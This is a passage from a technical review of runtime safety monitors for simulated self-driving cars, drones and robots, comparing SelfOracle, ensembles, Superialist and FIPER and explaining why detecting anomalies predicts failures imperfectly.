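| Extreme weather | 72% | 19% | 22% | 42% | 100% |
| Moderate weather | 44% | 12% | 26% | 91% | 91% |
| Faulty networks | 65% | 43% | 63% | 100% | 98% |
| All, F3 | 75% | 66% | 76% | 90% | 94% |

SelfOracle did well in extreme weather, where the images remain unfamiliar for a long time. In moderate weather, its recall was much lower three seconds before a failure than two seconds before, as was the recall of dropout and both ensembles. There may be less to detect that early in milder conditions. On the faulty networks, SelfOracle missed more than half of the failures two seconds before they happened, while the other monitors caught at least 96%.

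Grewal and colleagues conclude that ensembles outperform SelfOracle under all conditions. This is true of the ensemble of 50, but not of the smaller ones they recommend for practical use. In extreme weather, ensembles of 5 and 10 both had a precision of 42% and an F3 of 87%, compared with 72% and 92% for SelfOracle. Dropout's overall F3 was almost the same as SelfOracle's, but dropout caught more failures and raised more false alarms.

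The ensembles' success on the faulty networks is surprising, because the networks in the ensembles apparently weren't driving. The researchers ran them on existing recordings of a damaged DAVE-2 steering, and kept only ensemble members that could complete several laps without a failure. These healthy networks could assess only the damaged network's camera images, as SelfOracle does, and not how uncertain that network was.

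In about 80% of cases, the images contained a usable warning three seconds ahead, probably because the car was already drifting from its normal path. A lack of information in the images therefore can't explain SelfOracle's low recall on these recordings. The reconstruction error often missed the warning. If the car is half a metre off course, the image still looks much like normal road, but the correct steering angle may be quite different. Networks trained to steer are presumably more sensitive to such differences than an autoencoder, which treats every pixel alike.

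### Running costs

Without a graphics processor, the ensemble of 5 took 2.5 milliseconds per image, SelfOracle took 12.8 and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 runs and 46.9 with 128, and the extra runs didn't improve its predictions. Grewal and colleagues report that ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. If they mean the ensemble of 5, ThirdEye took about 260 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera recording 10 frames per second.

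The memory figures are harder to interpret. The ensemble of 50 used 1.37 gigabytes, ThirdEye 7.3 and SelfOracle 27.6. A variational autoencoder for small camera images should need far less than that, so SelfOracle's figure probably reflects the test program more than the method.

The ensembles needed few computing resources because DAVE-2 is tiny, at about 4.7 megabytes per network. Running five copies of a much larger driving network could be impractical, while the resources needed for an autoencoder wouldn't change. An ensemble also requires training the driving network several times. For dropout, the researchers had to add dropout layers throughout DAVE-2 and retrain it.

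### Why SelfOracle's results changed

The three studies all tested SelfOracle on DAVE-2 in the same kinds of extreme weather, but their results differ widely:

| Study | Setting | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and Calzana | 5% | 76% | 33% |
| Stocco and Calzana | 1% | 55% | 37% |
| Stocco and colleagues | 5% | 87% | 23% |
| Grewal and colleagues | 1% | 95% | 72% |

The two studies with a 1% setting differ most in precision, probably mainly because they counted false alarms in different driving conditions. In altered conditions, Stocco and Calzana recorded 107 correct alarms and 183 false ones for DAVE-2, a precision of 37%. In sun, SelfOracle raised false alarms in about 4 of roughly 1,400 windows (0.3%). If only those 4 had counted, precision would have been 96%. Grewal and colleagues describe counting false alarms on sunny drives, which could explain more than the whole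 increase in precision.

It is less clear whether false alarms were counted only on the sunny lap. In extreme weather, the ensemble of 5 caught every failure with 42% precision, or about 1.4 false alarms for each failure caught. But its threshold was set to give a false alarm in 0.1% of windows, and a sunny lap contains only about 500 one-second windows, so the monitor should have raised about one false alarm every two sunny laps. Either the fitted threshold was badly wrong for the sunny lap that goes with these recordings, or some of the false alarms came from bad weather.

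Other changes affected recall as well as precision. Both later studies scored alarms one to three seconds before a failure, instead of five to eight, and used the highest error in a window instead of the average. In the comparison by Stocco and colleagues, switching from the average to the highest error raised SelfOracle's overall recall from 61% to 86% and its precision from 18% to 31%. The recordings came from different machines, so the earlier fixed windows of 15 frames could cover different amounts of time. Grewal and colleagues then matched the length of each window to the recording's actual frame rate.

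These choices reversed the ranking of ThirdEye and SelfOracle. In the 2022 study, ThirdEye's F3 was 85% and SelfOracle's was 57%, but in the 2024 study, ThirdEye's was 66% and SelfOracle's was 75%. SelfOracle's higher threshold setting can't explain ThirdEye's drop, because ThirdEye's setting stayed at 5%. In each study, the new method performed best. That doesn't make the results wrong, but the studies share two authors and much of their data, so they are a poor substitute for independent replication.

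The large differences are more trustworthy. SelfOracle had lower recall than ThirdEye on faulty networks in both comparisons, even though the scoring rules differed between them. It is much less certain which monitor is better overall.

### From simulation to physical cars

None of the three studies tested its monitor on a physical car. Stocco and colleagues defend using simulators by citing earlier work that found simulated and real driving data comparable, while Grewal and colleagues list tests on physical vehicles as future work. Pomerleau's early experiment took place on a real road, but it compared reconstruction error with steering error and didn't test whether the monitor could predict a crash.

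To use SelfOracle in a real car, a developer would have to train a new autoencoder on real drives, because real camera images would all look unlike the simulated ones used to train the original. The developer would also have to fit a new threshold, which varied from track to track even in the simulator. Real roads also change with the seasons, roadworks and traffic. Stocco and Tonella's retraining method could help with these changes. It greatly reduced false alarms without losing the ability to predict failures, but they too tested it in Udacity's simulator.

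The simulated weather could make the results better or worse than they would be in real weather. The simulator draws rain as particles and changes the light and sky. Real rain also leaves drops on the lens and reflections on the road, which might make dangerous conditions easier to detect but would probably cause more false alarms in rain that the car can handle.

Precision is the figure least likely to hold on public roads, because it depends on how often failures occur, and a car there must fail far less often than the simulated cars did.

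The driving task in these tests was also narrow. DAVE-2, a ten-layer network, only had to keep the car on the road at no more than 30 miles per hour. A system that brakes for pedestrians, changes lanes and plans a route can fail in ways these recordings don't contain. Grewal and colleagues leave for later work systems with separate modules for perception, planning and control. Newer monitors, such as the 2026 collision predictor that Cheng and colleagues tested with Apollo, address more complicated driving, but they learn from examples of failure.

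Results from before 2025 are still useful evidence about what reconstruction error can detect, but they don't establish that a monitor needs access to the inside of the driving network. The ensembles predicted failures of networks they apparently had no access to, which agrees with the 2026 audit by Advani, Hogale and Kumar.

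## How well does a drone's steering reveal uncertainty and coming danger?

Unlike the camera monitors for cars, Superialist, the drone monitor by Khatiri and colleagues, checks steering commands. It uses only the heading, which is the direction the drone should face. In simulation, its alarms closely matched people's judgements of whether a drone had hesitated, but they were much less reliable for telling whether the flight was dangerous. The study's headline figure, a warning up to 50 seconds ahead, is an average over at most 13 flights, and it is that high in large part because the drones approached the obstacles slowly.

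### Searching for difficult flights

All the flights were simulated in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The drone flew a three-waypoint mission while PX4's obstacle-avoidance module steered it around two boxes. When the boxes were easy to avoid, the drone stayed more than 3.5 metres from them, so random arrangements would probably have produced few flights worth studying.

Khatiri and colleagues therefore used Surrealist, a search program from their earlier work. It simulates a flight, moves a box and simulates the flight again, trying to lower a score. In the original version, the score was the drone's smallest combined distance from the boxes during the flight. Lowering it produced dangerous flights, but they resembled each other, and the search didn't look for hesitation.

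For the new study, the researchers let the program resize and rotate a box as well as move it. They also changed the score to favour scenarios in which the drone flew differently each time. The sensors, the path planning and the simulator all involve some randomness, so the same scenario can produce different flights. The researchers assumed that a drone whose path varies a lot between runs is less certain of its route, and they report that such scenarios did show more signs of uncertainty. The new score is:

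score = s − v if v > 65, otherwise s

Here s is the smallest combined distance from the boxes, and v measures how much the runs differ. The program calculates v by comparing each flight path with the average path and taking the mean of the results. It compares them using dynamic time warping, which lines up similar parts of two paths even if the drone flew one of them more slowly. Once v passes 65, variation between runs affects the score far more than distance does. For example, if the drone is 2 metres from each box at the closest point, s is 4. The score is then 4 if v is 60, but −66 if v is 70.

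The researchers started the search from six arrangements of the boxes and simulated each scenario nine times, which gave about 5,000 flights. They then kept only the most varied of the six resulting collections, with 956 flights, and added 542 flights from their earlier study. These flights form three sets:

- **Training set:** 767 flights in 86 scenarios, from the middle of the new search.
- **Varied test set:** 189 flights in 21 scenarios, from the beginning and end of the same search, to make them less similar to the training flights.
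- **Older test set:** 542 flights in 53 scenarios, which the original version of Surrealist had generated.

The monitor's results therefore come from 731 test flights, not 5,000. An important advantage of these flights is that the drone got into trouble because its own planner couldn't easily cope with the obstacles. Earlier studies often tested drone monitors on artificial faults instead, such as false values inserted into sensor readings.

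### What the labels measure

The three researchers who judged the safety of each test flight from its plot also judged its certainty. They called a flight certain if the drone followed a clear, smooth path, and uncertain if part of the path was erratic or inconsistent. An occasional change of course didn't count as uncertainty, because the drone has to discover the boxes as it flies.

When they labelled flights as safe or unsafe, they considered the shape of the path as well as the distance to obstacles. A rule from their earlier work used distance alone and counted any flight within 1.5 metres of an obstacle as unsafe. Their labels disagree with that rule on 9% of the flights in the varied set and 12% in the older set, mainly because they judged some flights within 1.5 metres to be safe.

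This makes the safety labels more realistic, but it also ties them to the certainty labels. Between 1 and 3 metres from an obstacle, the safety label depended on how risky the path looked, and the same people judged certainty from the path's shape. A wavering path could therefore lead them to label a flight both uncertain and unsafe, which would make uncertainty look like a better sign of danger than it is.

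The plots also show only the drone's path, which is smoother than the steering commands because of inertia. If Superialist correctly detected wavering in the commands that was barely visible in the path, the alarm would count as false.

### Why the monitor uses only the heading

Khatiri and colleagues tried training the autoencoder on the whole command (three coordinates and a heading), on the coordinates alone and on the heading alone. The heading was the most reliable sign of uncertainty. Adding the coordinates made the network overfit, meaning it learned the training flights too closely to work well on new ones. All the flights followed the same mission, so the coordinates may have let the network memorise the route.

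The drone's heading is informative because its only stereo camera faces forward. According to *Obstacle Avoidance*, a page of the PX4 autopilot's documentation, the avoidance software fully controls the heading, and the drone always moves within its current field of view. If the camera shows no way through, the drone has to turn to find one.

The planner's design may add to the turning. The code repository for the avoidance module describes two route planners. The more widely used one needs less computing power, but PX4 notes that it doesn't store information about areas it has explored. If the simulated drone used this planner, it may have turned back towards gaps it had already examined.

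A drone with cameras on several sides could look for a route without turning as much, so its heading might reveal less. This would be easy to test because the avoidance software can already simulate a drone with cameras facing left, right and forward.

### From headings to an alarm

Superialist examines 25 headings from a 5-second window, a length the researchers chose after trying windows from 2.5 to 20 seconds. The program corrects the headings in two ways before they reach the autoencoder.

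PX4 records headings from −180 to 180 degrees. If a drone's heading increases by 10 degrees from 175, the recorded value jumps to −175. The program adds or subtracts 360 degrees to remove such jumps, then subtracts the window's average heading from each value. Headings of 88, 90 and 92 degrees become −2, 0 and 2, and so do headings of 178, 180 and 182. The same change in heading therefore gives the same values whichever way the drone is facing.

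Subtracting the average also removes information about where the drone is going. A drone that flies straight at a box without turning produces 25 zeros, which should be one of the easiest inputs to reproduce. Superialist can therefore detect when a drone is searching for a route, but not when it confidently chooses a bad one.

The autoencoder is small, with two convolutional layers in its encoder and two layers in its decoder, which rebuilds the window. Each filter in the encoder covers three consecutive headings. The researchers also considered clustering, which would compare each window with groups of typical ones. Unlike an autoencoder, clustering needs a distance measure that can tell uncertain behaviour from certain behaviour.

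The training flights had no labels, and 325 of the 767 came within 1.5 metres of a box. To find nominal data automatically, the researchers kept a window only if the drone stayed more than 3 metres from the boxes for the next 50 seconds. This left 17,191 of the 37,810 windows, or about 12 hours of flight.

The filter selects flight away from obstacles, which isn't quite the same as certain flight. It can keep a window in which the drone wavers in open space, and it excludes one in which the drone smoothly passes a box at 2 metres. An autoencoder trained on the filtered windows might treat any flight near an obstacle as abnormal. In the tests, however, Superialist raised alarms on only about 2% of the flights labelled certain, even though the searches had, by design, placed the boxes close to the drone's path.

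Normal manoeuvres, such as a turn at a waypoint, can briefly raise the reconstruction error. Superialist therefore raises an alarm only if the average error over four consecutive windows exceeds 0.3. Each window overlaps the next by half, so each alarm depends on 12.5 seconds of data.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.3 from a histogram of the errors on the nominal data. Most errors were below 0.05, few were above 0.2 and the largest was 0.4. They set the threshold below the maximum because they wanted to catch uncertainty early and suspected that the filter had let some anomalies through. At 0.3, only 39 nominal windows from four flights counted as uncertain. The researchers inspected them and found that all four flights really were uncertain. This supports the choice of threshold, but milder hesitation may remain among the windows below it.

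The threshold, a squared error of 0.3, corresponds to a typical heading error of about 31 degrees if the program measures headings in radians, as PX4 does. If the drone abruptly turns by 90 degrees and the autoencoder outputs a constant heading, the error in one window can reach about 0.6, but the average over four windows stays below 0.3, so this single turn doesn't raise an alarm. If the drone keeps swinging from side to side, and each window full of swinging has an error of 0.6, the average passes the threshold after about 7.5 seconds.

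### Good at detecting hesitation, weaker at predicting danger

Khatiri and colleagues scored the same alarms twice, once against the certainty labels and once against the safety labels:

| | Varied test set | Older test set |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 189 | 542 |
| Flights labelled uncertain | 32 | 166 |
| Flights labelled unsafe | 25 | 138 |
| Flights with an alarm | 30 | 162 |
| Precision for uncertainty | 90.0% | 95.7% |
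| Recall for uncertainty | 84.4% | 93.4% |
| Precision for unsafe flight | 43.3% | 74.1% |
| Recall for unsafe flight | 52.0% | 87.0% |

Superialist missed only 5 uncertain flights in the varied set and 11 in the older set. The varied set probably contains more borderline cases, since the three raters disagreed about it more often. The strong results on the older set also show that the monitor can work on scenarios from a search that wasn't used for its training data.

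When used to predict danger, Superialist missed 12 of the 25 unsafe flights in the varied set and 18 of the 138 in the older set. In two of the unsafe flights that the paper illustrates, the drone adjusted its direction several times but then chose its final route without hesitation. A better autoencoder might still miss such flights, because their headings may contain little that is unusual.

Superialist raised alarms on about 10% of the safe flights in each set. Its precision was much lower in the varied set because fewer of the flights were unsafe and it detected a smaller share of the unsafe ones. In both sets, a flight with an alarm was about three times as likely to be unsafe as an average flight.

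The paper also reports that 84.7% of the safety predictions in the varied set were correct. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have been correct for 86.8% of those flights, because most of them were safe. Such a monitor would be useless, so this comparison mainly shows that accuracy is a poor measure when danger is uncommon. In the older set, Superialist was correct for 88.9% of the flights, compared with 74.5% for a monitor that never raised an alarm.

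The varied set is small enough for chance to affect the results noticeably. Superialist caught 13 of the set's 25 unsafe flights, a recall of 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 70%. This interval is probably too narrow because it treats every flight as independent, when the flights come from only 21 scenarios and all nine runs of a scenario have the same obstacles.

### How much warning the drones really gave

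The advertised 50 seconds is the average time in the varied set between the first alarm and the drone coming within 1 metre of an obstacle. In the older set, the average was about 42 seconds. Khatiri and colleagues still used the phrase "up to 50 seconds in advance" to announce a conference talk in April 2026.

*Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a doctoral dissertation by the study's lead author (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), reports that the averages cover only true positives, meaning dangerous flights that the monitor caught. There were 13 of these in the varied set. The average may include even fewer flights, since a flight could count as unsafe without coming within 1 metre of an obstacle. If all the caught flights in both sets count equally, the overall average is about 43 seconds.

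With so few flights, one long warning can raise the average a lot. If the flight with about 210 seconds of warning belongs to the varied set, leaving it out would lower the average from 50 seconds to about 37. In another of the paper's examples, the drone crashed about 40 seconds after the first alarm.

The paper reports that the first signs of uncertainty always appeared at least a few seconds before the danger, but it doesn't give the median or shortest warning time.

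The distances help explain why the warnings were so long. At the first alarm, the drone was on average 3.45 metres from the nearest obstacle in the varied set and 3.72 metres in the older set. In the varied set, it then took 50 seconds to get about 2.5 metres closer and come within 1 metre of the obstacle, a net approach of about 5 centimetres per second. At PX4's maximum speed for obstacle avoidance, about 3 metres per second, the drone would cover that distance in less than a second.

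The drones hovered, turned and tried to find a way past the stationary boxes. Superialist typically raised its first alarm when the drone was already close to an obstacle, and the warning time was long because the drone then hesitated for a long time.

A pilot could still take over in that time, but this depends on the drone slowing down when it is uncertain. If a drone kept moving at 3 metres per second while its heading swung from side to side, it would travel more than 20 metres in the 7.5 seconds before the alarm in the earlier example. An approaching obstacle could also use up most of the warning time, even if the drone stopped.

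Khatiri and colleagues didn't test a simple distance alarm for comparison, so their results don't show how much warning the headings add. The drone already detects obstacles with a stereo camera, and a rule that raised an alarm at 3.5 metres might give similar lead times. It would probably raise many more false alarms, though, because a drone can pass an obstacle safely at that distance.

### Beyond two boxes in a simulator

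The tests used only a simulated drone, flying without wind. Real wind might make the planner correct its commands more often, which could cause false alarms because the nominal data contain no such corrections. A gust could also push the drone into an obstacle while the commands remained steady, leaving Superialist nothing to detect.

The study also leaves out moving obstacles, because PX4's avoidance module isn't designed to handle them in complex situations. Static boxes are a reasonable place to start, but a drone near people, vehicles or other drones would face situations in which neither the planner nor the monitor has been tested.

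The dissertation reports the same experiments and adds no real flights. MazraehKhatiri leaves wind, moving obstacles and field tests to future work. The most interesting new evidence comes from work with ANYbotics, whose four-legged robot, ANYmal, also hesitated or moved erratically in some narrow gaps. ANYmal's navigation software sends high-level commands to a separate controller, much as PX4's avoidance module does, so an autoencoder could learn what normal commands look like. But this is only a proposal, and it isn't clear which of ANYmal's commands would correspond to the drone's heading.

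MazraehKhatiri also suggests using the alarms to improve the drone's software. Surrealist can reconstruct a real flight in simulation from its log and generate variations of it. If Superialist flagged a flight as uncertain, developers could reproduce the problem, fix the planner and test the fix on similar flights. False alarms would matter much less here than if they triggered an emergency stop, because they would waste only some simulation and inspection time.

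Khatiri and colleagues argue that Superialist would be easy to use with other planners because it needs only their commands. Connecting it to a new planner might well be easy, but that planner could turn the drone less often or for different reasons. Developers would at least have to collect new nominal data, choose a new threshold and check that the heading still reveals hesitation. They may have to do this soon, because PX4 lists the study's avoidance module as no longer maintained.

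## Why does accuracy fall when the task is to predict failure?

Superialist was right about hesitation far more often than about danger, mainly because drones often hesitate safely and sometimes fly into danger without hesitating. The labels that Khatiri and colleagues gave their test flights make it possible to calculate how much a better detector would have helped:

| Flights | Varied test set | Older test set |
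|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and unsafe | 16 | 123 |
| Uncertain but safe | 16 | 43 |
| Certain but unsafe | 9 | 15 |
| Certain and safe | 148 | 361 |

A perfect uncertainty detector would raise an alarm on every uncertain flight and on no others. In the varied set, it would raise 32 alarms, 16 of them on unsafe flights, so its precision in predicting danger would be 50%. It would catch 16 of the 25 unsafe flights, a recall of 64%. In the older set, its precision would be 74% (123 of 166) and its recall 89% (123 of 138).

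This perfect detector would catch only three more unsafe flights than Superialist did in each set (16 instead of 13, and 123 instead of 120). It would raise almost the same number of false alarms (16 instead of 17, and 43 instead of 42). A better autoencoder that still detected the same thing would therefore predict danger only slightly better.

Uncertainty is still a strong sign of danger. In the varied set, 50% of the uncertain flights were unsafe, compared with 6% of the certain ones. In the older set, the shares were 74% and 4%.

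These ceilings are estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in the varied set of 34% to 66% for precision and 45% to 80% for recall. The true ceilings may be lower, because the same people judged both safety and certainty from the same plots.

### The general relation

Let A stand for an anomaly, such as an uncertain flight, and F for a failure. P(F | A) is the probability of a failure when there is an anomaly. A monitor's alarm is right about the anomaly with probability p, its precision for anomalies. A failure then follows with probability P(F | A). If the alarm is wrong about the anomaly, a failure can still follow by coincidence, with probability P(F | no A). Adding the two cases gives:

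precision for failure = p · P(F | A) + (1 − p) · P(F | no A)

For recall, the calculation starts from the failures. A share P(A | F) of them involve an anomaly, and the monitor catches these at its usual recall for anomalies, r. In the rest it raises an alarm only by accident, at its false alarm rate for anomalies, f:

recall for failure = r · P(A | F) + f · (1 − P(A | F))

Both formulas assume that alarms depend on failure only through the anomaly, so the monitor is no more likely to flag an uncertain flight that will end in failure than one that will not.

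In the varied set, 27 of Superialist's 30 alarms were right about uncertainty, so p is 0.90. It caught 27 of the 32 uncertain flights (r = 0.84) and raised alarms on 3 of the 157 certain ones (f = 0.02). The predicted precision for danger is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.06, or about 46%. The predicted recall is 0.84 × 0.64 + 0.02 × 0.36, or about 55%. The same calculation for both sets gives:

| | Perfect uncertainty detector | Predicted for Superialist | Observed |
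|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, varied set | 50% | 46% | 43% |
| Precision, older set | 74% | 71% | 74% |
| Recall, varied set | 64% | 55% | 52% |
| Recall, older set | 89% | 83% | 87% |

The formulas' predictions are close to the actual results. For the older set, they predict that Superialist would catch about 115 unsafe flights, and it caught 120. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large if the flights were independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. Superialist plausibly did better than predicted because the uncertain flights it missed were mostly mild cases that ended safely.

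### Why the ceiling is not strict

Khatiri and colleagues call 50% and 74% the upper bound on precision, but that holds only for a detector that flags exactly the flights people labelled uncertain. An autoencoder produces a score, and if the score rises with the severity of the anomaly, a higher threshold can raise precision above these figures.

Suppose 100 drones waver. Fifty waver briefly, and 10 of these end up in danger. The other 50 waver for a long time, and 40 of these end up in danger. A monitor that flags all 100 has a precision of 50%. One that flags only the long wavering has a precision of 80%, but it misses 10 dangerous flights.

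A lower threshold can raise recall above its ceiling in the same way, by catching slight hesitation that the raters ignored. But moving the threshold usually improves one measure and worsens the other. The score can exceed both ceilings at once only if it tracks danger more closely than the certainty labels do. Khatiri and colleagues suggest adding the drone's speed and signals from inside the obstacle-avoidance module.

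*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that severity matters with evidence from other robots, which learn tasks from human demonstrations. According to the paper, the networks controlling these robots can often handle a brief or mild departure from familiar conditions. Several unfamiliar observations in a row are more dangerous, because each poor action can make the next situation harder. Monitors that scored only the current moment, instead of a recent stretch of time, raised false alarms on most successful runs.

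### Anomalies that the system can handle

Half of the uncertain flights in the varied set were safe, as were about a quarter of those in the older set. In some of them, the drone wavered for a few seconds and then found a safe path. An alarm on such a flight correctly detects uncertainty but counts as a false alarm when the task is to predict failure.

Römer and colleagues found the same problem in five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They changed the objects' sizes, positions or starting arrangement, and the robots coped with some of the changes. PCA-kmeans, a monitor that measures only how unfamiliar an observation is, raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

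The FIPER monitor raises an alarm only when two signals are high at the same time. One signal is novelty, which FIPER measures by training a network on observations from successful runs to match the outputs of a second, randomly initialised network. The two networks' outputs tend to differ when an observation is unfamiliar.

The other signal is uncertainty about what to do next. FIPER draws many possible sequences of actions from the robot's control network and measures their entropy, which is low when the actions form a few tight groups. Variance would be misleading because it is large when half of the sequences pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, even though the robot may be able to do either reliably.

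When the monitor required both signals to raise an alarm, it caught 91% of failures and left 65% of successful runs without an alarm. When either signal was enough, it caught practically every failure but left only 5% of successful runs without an alarm. Requiring the second signal limits alarms to anomalies that more often lead to failure, which raises P(F | A) in the precision formula.

The combination still raised a false alarm on about a third of successful runs. A different way of setting the thresholds reduced that to 16%, but recall fell to 72%. On the block-stacking task, PCA-kmeans was slightly more accurate than FIPER, so a second signal doesn't help on every task.

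### Failures in familiar conditions

A monitor can also miss a failure because nothing looks unusual beforehand. Nine of the 25 unsafe flights in the varied set and 15 of the 138 in the older set showed no significant uncertainty.

A robot can also fail by steadily taking actions that don't solve the task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) therefore separates these failures from erratic ones. Its monitor, Sentinel, looks for erratic failures by measuring how abruptly the robot's planned actions change. For the steady failures, it uses a separate model that interprets images and text to judge progress.

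The clearest evidence comes from *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), in which Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch tried to predict when YOLOv8, a network that finds objects in images, would miss a person. They counted a photograph as unsafe if YOLOv8 missed anyone in it. The test photographs came from the same collection as YOLOv8's training images, so the two sets were similar.

Three novelty detectors were barely better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.55 (chance is 0.5). One of them, ViM, finds the 100 directions in which YOLOv8's internal features vary most at each image scale, then measures how much of the features lies outside those directions. This is essentially the reconstruction error of a linear autoencoder.

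The poor results make sense because small or partly hidden people are hard to find but common in ordinary photographs, so they aren't novel. A monitor that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on examples of missed people reached an AUROC of 0.93, so the images and YOLOv8's features did contain signs other than novelty that a person would be missed.

On unfamiliar kinds of image, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the AUROC rose to 0.66 for ViM and 0.69 for another novelty detector, because unfamiliarity was now causing some of the mistakes. The third detector's AUROC stayed at 0.52.

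SelfOracle's results fit this pattern. In Grewal and colleagues' test on simulated cars, its average recall was 95% in extreme weather but 57% when the driving network was faulty and the weather was sunny.

### Outcomes that are still open

Predicting a failure is harder than detecting an anomaly in the present because the outcome may not be settled yet. Khatiri and colleagues' simulations included randomness, so a drone could pass a test in some of its nine runs and fail it in others.

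Suppose a drone hesitates in front of the same gap in all nine runs, then passes safely in five and comes too close in four. A monitor that raises an alarm before the gap in every run correctly detects the hesitation each time, but its precision for predicting danger is 44%. No monitor could do better at that moment if the outcome depended on randomness that came later.

An alarm in this situation is better understood as a sign of risk than as a failed prediction. Whether a 44% risk justifies an intervention depends on the intervention's downsides and the harm a failure would cause.

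Earlier warnings are also harder because the signs of failure may not have appeared yet. Averaged over Grewal and colleagues' three sets of recordings, SelfOracle's recall fell from 94% one second before a failure to 79% at two seconds and 64% at three. Over the same intervals, recall for the ensemble of five driving networks fell from 100% to 97% and then 84%. Part of SelfOracle's decline is probably specific to the autoencoder, since the ensemble's recall fell much less, but the signs also seem to be weaker at three seconds.

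### Failures that are rarer than the anomaly

When failures are rarer than anomalies, not every anomaly can lead to one. The exact relation is:

P(F | A) = P(A | F) · P(F) / P(A)

A perfect anomaly detector's precision for failure is its recall for failure multiplied by the ratio of failures to anomalies. The varied set had 25 unsafe flights and 32 uncertain ones, a ratio of 0.78, so precision could not have exceeded 78% even if every unsafe flight had been uncertain. Only 64% were, so precision would be 0.64 × 0.78, or 50%. In the older set, it would be 0.89 × 0.83, or 74%.

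The rarity of failures matters relatively little in these tests because the search program deliberately produced dangerous flights. On a real road, it could matter more than any other factor. If fog is present for 5% of driving time and only 0.01% of driving time comes just before a failure, even a perfect fog detector can't predict failure with a precision above 0.2%. A failure predictor would have to distinguish dangerous fog from other fog.

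### Failures that an alarm prevents

In service, a monitor's measured accuracy can also fall because its alarms prevent failures. If an alarm prompts a pilot to take over and the drone lands safely, the records contain an alarm but no failure, so a simple count would treat the alarm as false.

The effect could be large. Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, 50 of which would have preceded a failure, and misses 28 other failures. Its precision is 50% and its recall 64%. If pilots prevent 45 of the 50 failures, the records show only five correct predictions, and the monitor appears to have a precision of 5% and a recall of 15%.

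This can't explain Superialist's results, because nobody intervened in the simulated flights. But it would affect the use Khatiri and colleagues propose, in which an alarm alerts a remote pilot or triggers an automatic recovery. To judge such alarms fairly, developers would need to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. They could recreate the flight in a simulator and let it continue, but they would need several runs, since a single safe run proves little when the outcome is partly random.

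### Should a monitor look for unfamiliar data or for errors?

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers have been setting monitors the wrong task. In their view, a monitor exists to catch a network's errors, and out-of-distribution detection is only a substitute for that. They define a network's scope as the inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here f(x) is the network's answer for input x, and Ω(x) is the true answer. In out-of-model-scope detection, a perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside the model's scope and on no others.

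One advantage of this definition is that it depends on the network. Two networks trained on the same images can make different mistakes, so each needs its own monitor. A perfect out-of-distribution detector would be the same for both, because it depends only on the training data.

It is also hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution. In Guérin and colleagues' brightness test, accuracy kept falling as the images became brighter, to 55% at a factor of 3 and 38% at a factor of 4, with no obvious point at which the images became out-of-distribution. It is much easier to tell whether each answer is correct, at least while the image is still recognisable.

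To test the argument, they simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, with two classifiers for each. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects that the classifier had no category for, which it always gets wrong, the median recall for errors was below 93%, because the classifiers also made mistakes on familiar images. With altered images, such as blurred ones, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

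That 93% depends heavily on how many of the test images show novel objects. If a classifier gets 6.3% of familiar images and every novel object wrong, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors when half of the images show novel objects. When only one image in 100 does, the detector catches 14%, because most errors then occur on familiar images. A test with many novel objects can therefore make a novelty detector look much safer than it would be in everyday use.

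The choice of task also affected which monitor looked best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which rejects an image if its features fall outside the range seen in training. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but this advantage didn't appear when they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar data.

They also propose fitting the monitor without the training examples that the network gets wrong. For Outside-the-Box, this raised average recall from 75% to 77% and left precision at about 68%. The gain is small, but the principle applies to autoencoders too. A recording of a car drifting out of its lane shouldn't count as nominal just because it was in the training data.

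Later work has largely accepted the argument. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the data are familiar. Dario and colleagues widen a network's scope to inputs on which it is acceptably accurate, which suits driving better because a steering angle can be slightly off and still be safe.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* uses the term "out-of-model-scope" differently, for inputs whose internal representation in the network lacks the features that its predictions normally rely on. A monitor based on this definition would discard a prediction that happened to be right for the wrong reasons, while Guérin and colleagues' perfect monitor would accept it.

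Detecting a network's errors doesn't fully solve the problem for a vehicle either, because the network can misread one frame without affecting the drive. An error is therefore also an imperfect sign of failure, and the formulas above apply to it as they do to an anomaly. It is probably a better sign than unfamiliarity because it concerns what the system does, but a test of a safety monitor should still count failures of the whole vehicle.

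### The case for anomaly detection

Guérin and colleagues treat detecting anomalies and detecting errors as two ways of evaluating a monitor, not of building one, so the strict choice between them is partly a misunderstanding. They assume that developers have no unsafe examples for training, and the monitors they test learn only from the network's training data. A developer can likewise train an autoencoder on nominal data and judge it by how well it predicts failures.

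Römer and colleagues give two reasons for building monitors without examples of failure. Producing failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and there are too many ways to fail for any collection to cover them all. A monitor trained on known failures may therefore miss new ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues' results give this concern some support. Their trained monitor's AUROC fell from 0.93 on familiar photographs to 0.80 on unfamiliar kinds of image. It was still the best monitor on average, but not on every kind of image. On sketches, YOLOv8 found 25% of the people without a monitor, 30% in the images the trained monitor accepted, and 34% in the images ViM accepted.

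An anomaly detector can also be useful without predicting failure. If developers have tested a car only in dry weather, the results provide little evidence of how safely it drives in snow. An alarm that the car has left the tested conditions is correct even if the car then drives well, but it is a mistake to treat that alarm as a forecast of a crash.

Sorting unfamiliar data by kind is also still useful for planning tests. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch, but they want developers to include every threat that a safety analysis identifies in the tests. A monitor might catch most errors in fog but few of those caused by a new kind of object, and an overall average would not show the difference.

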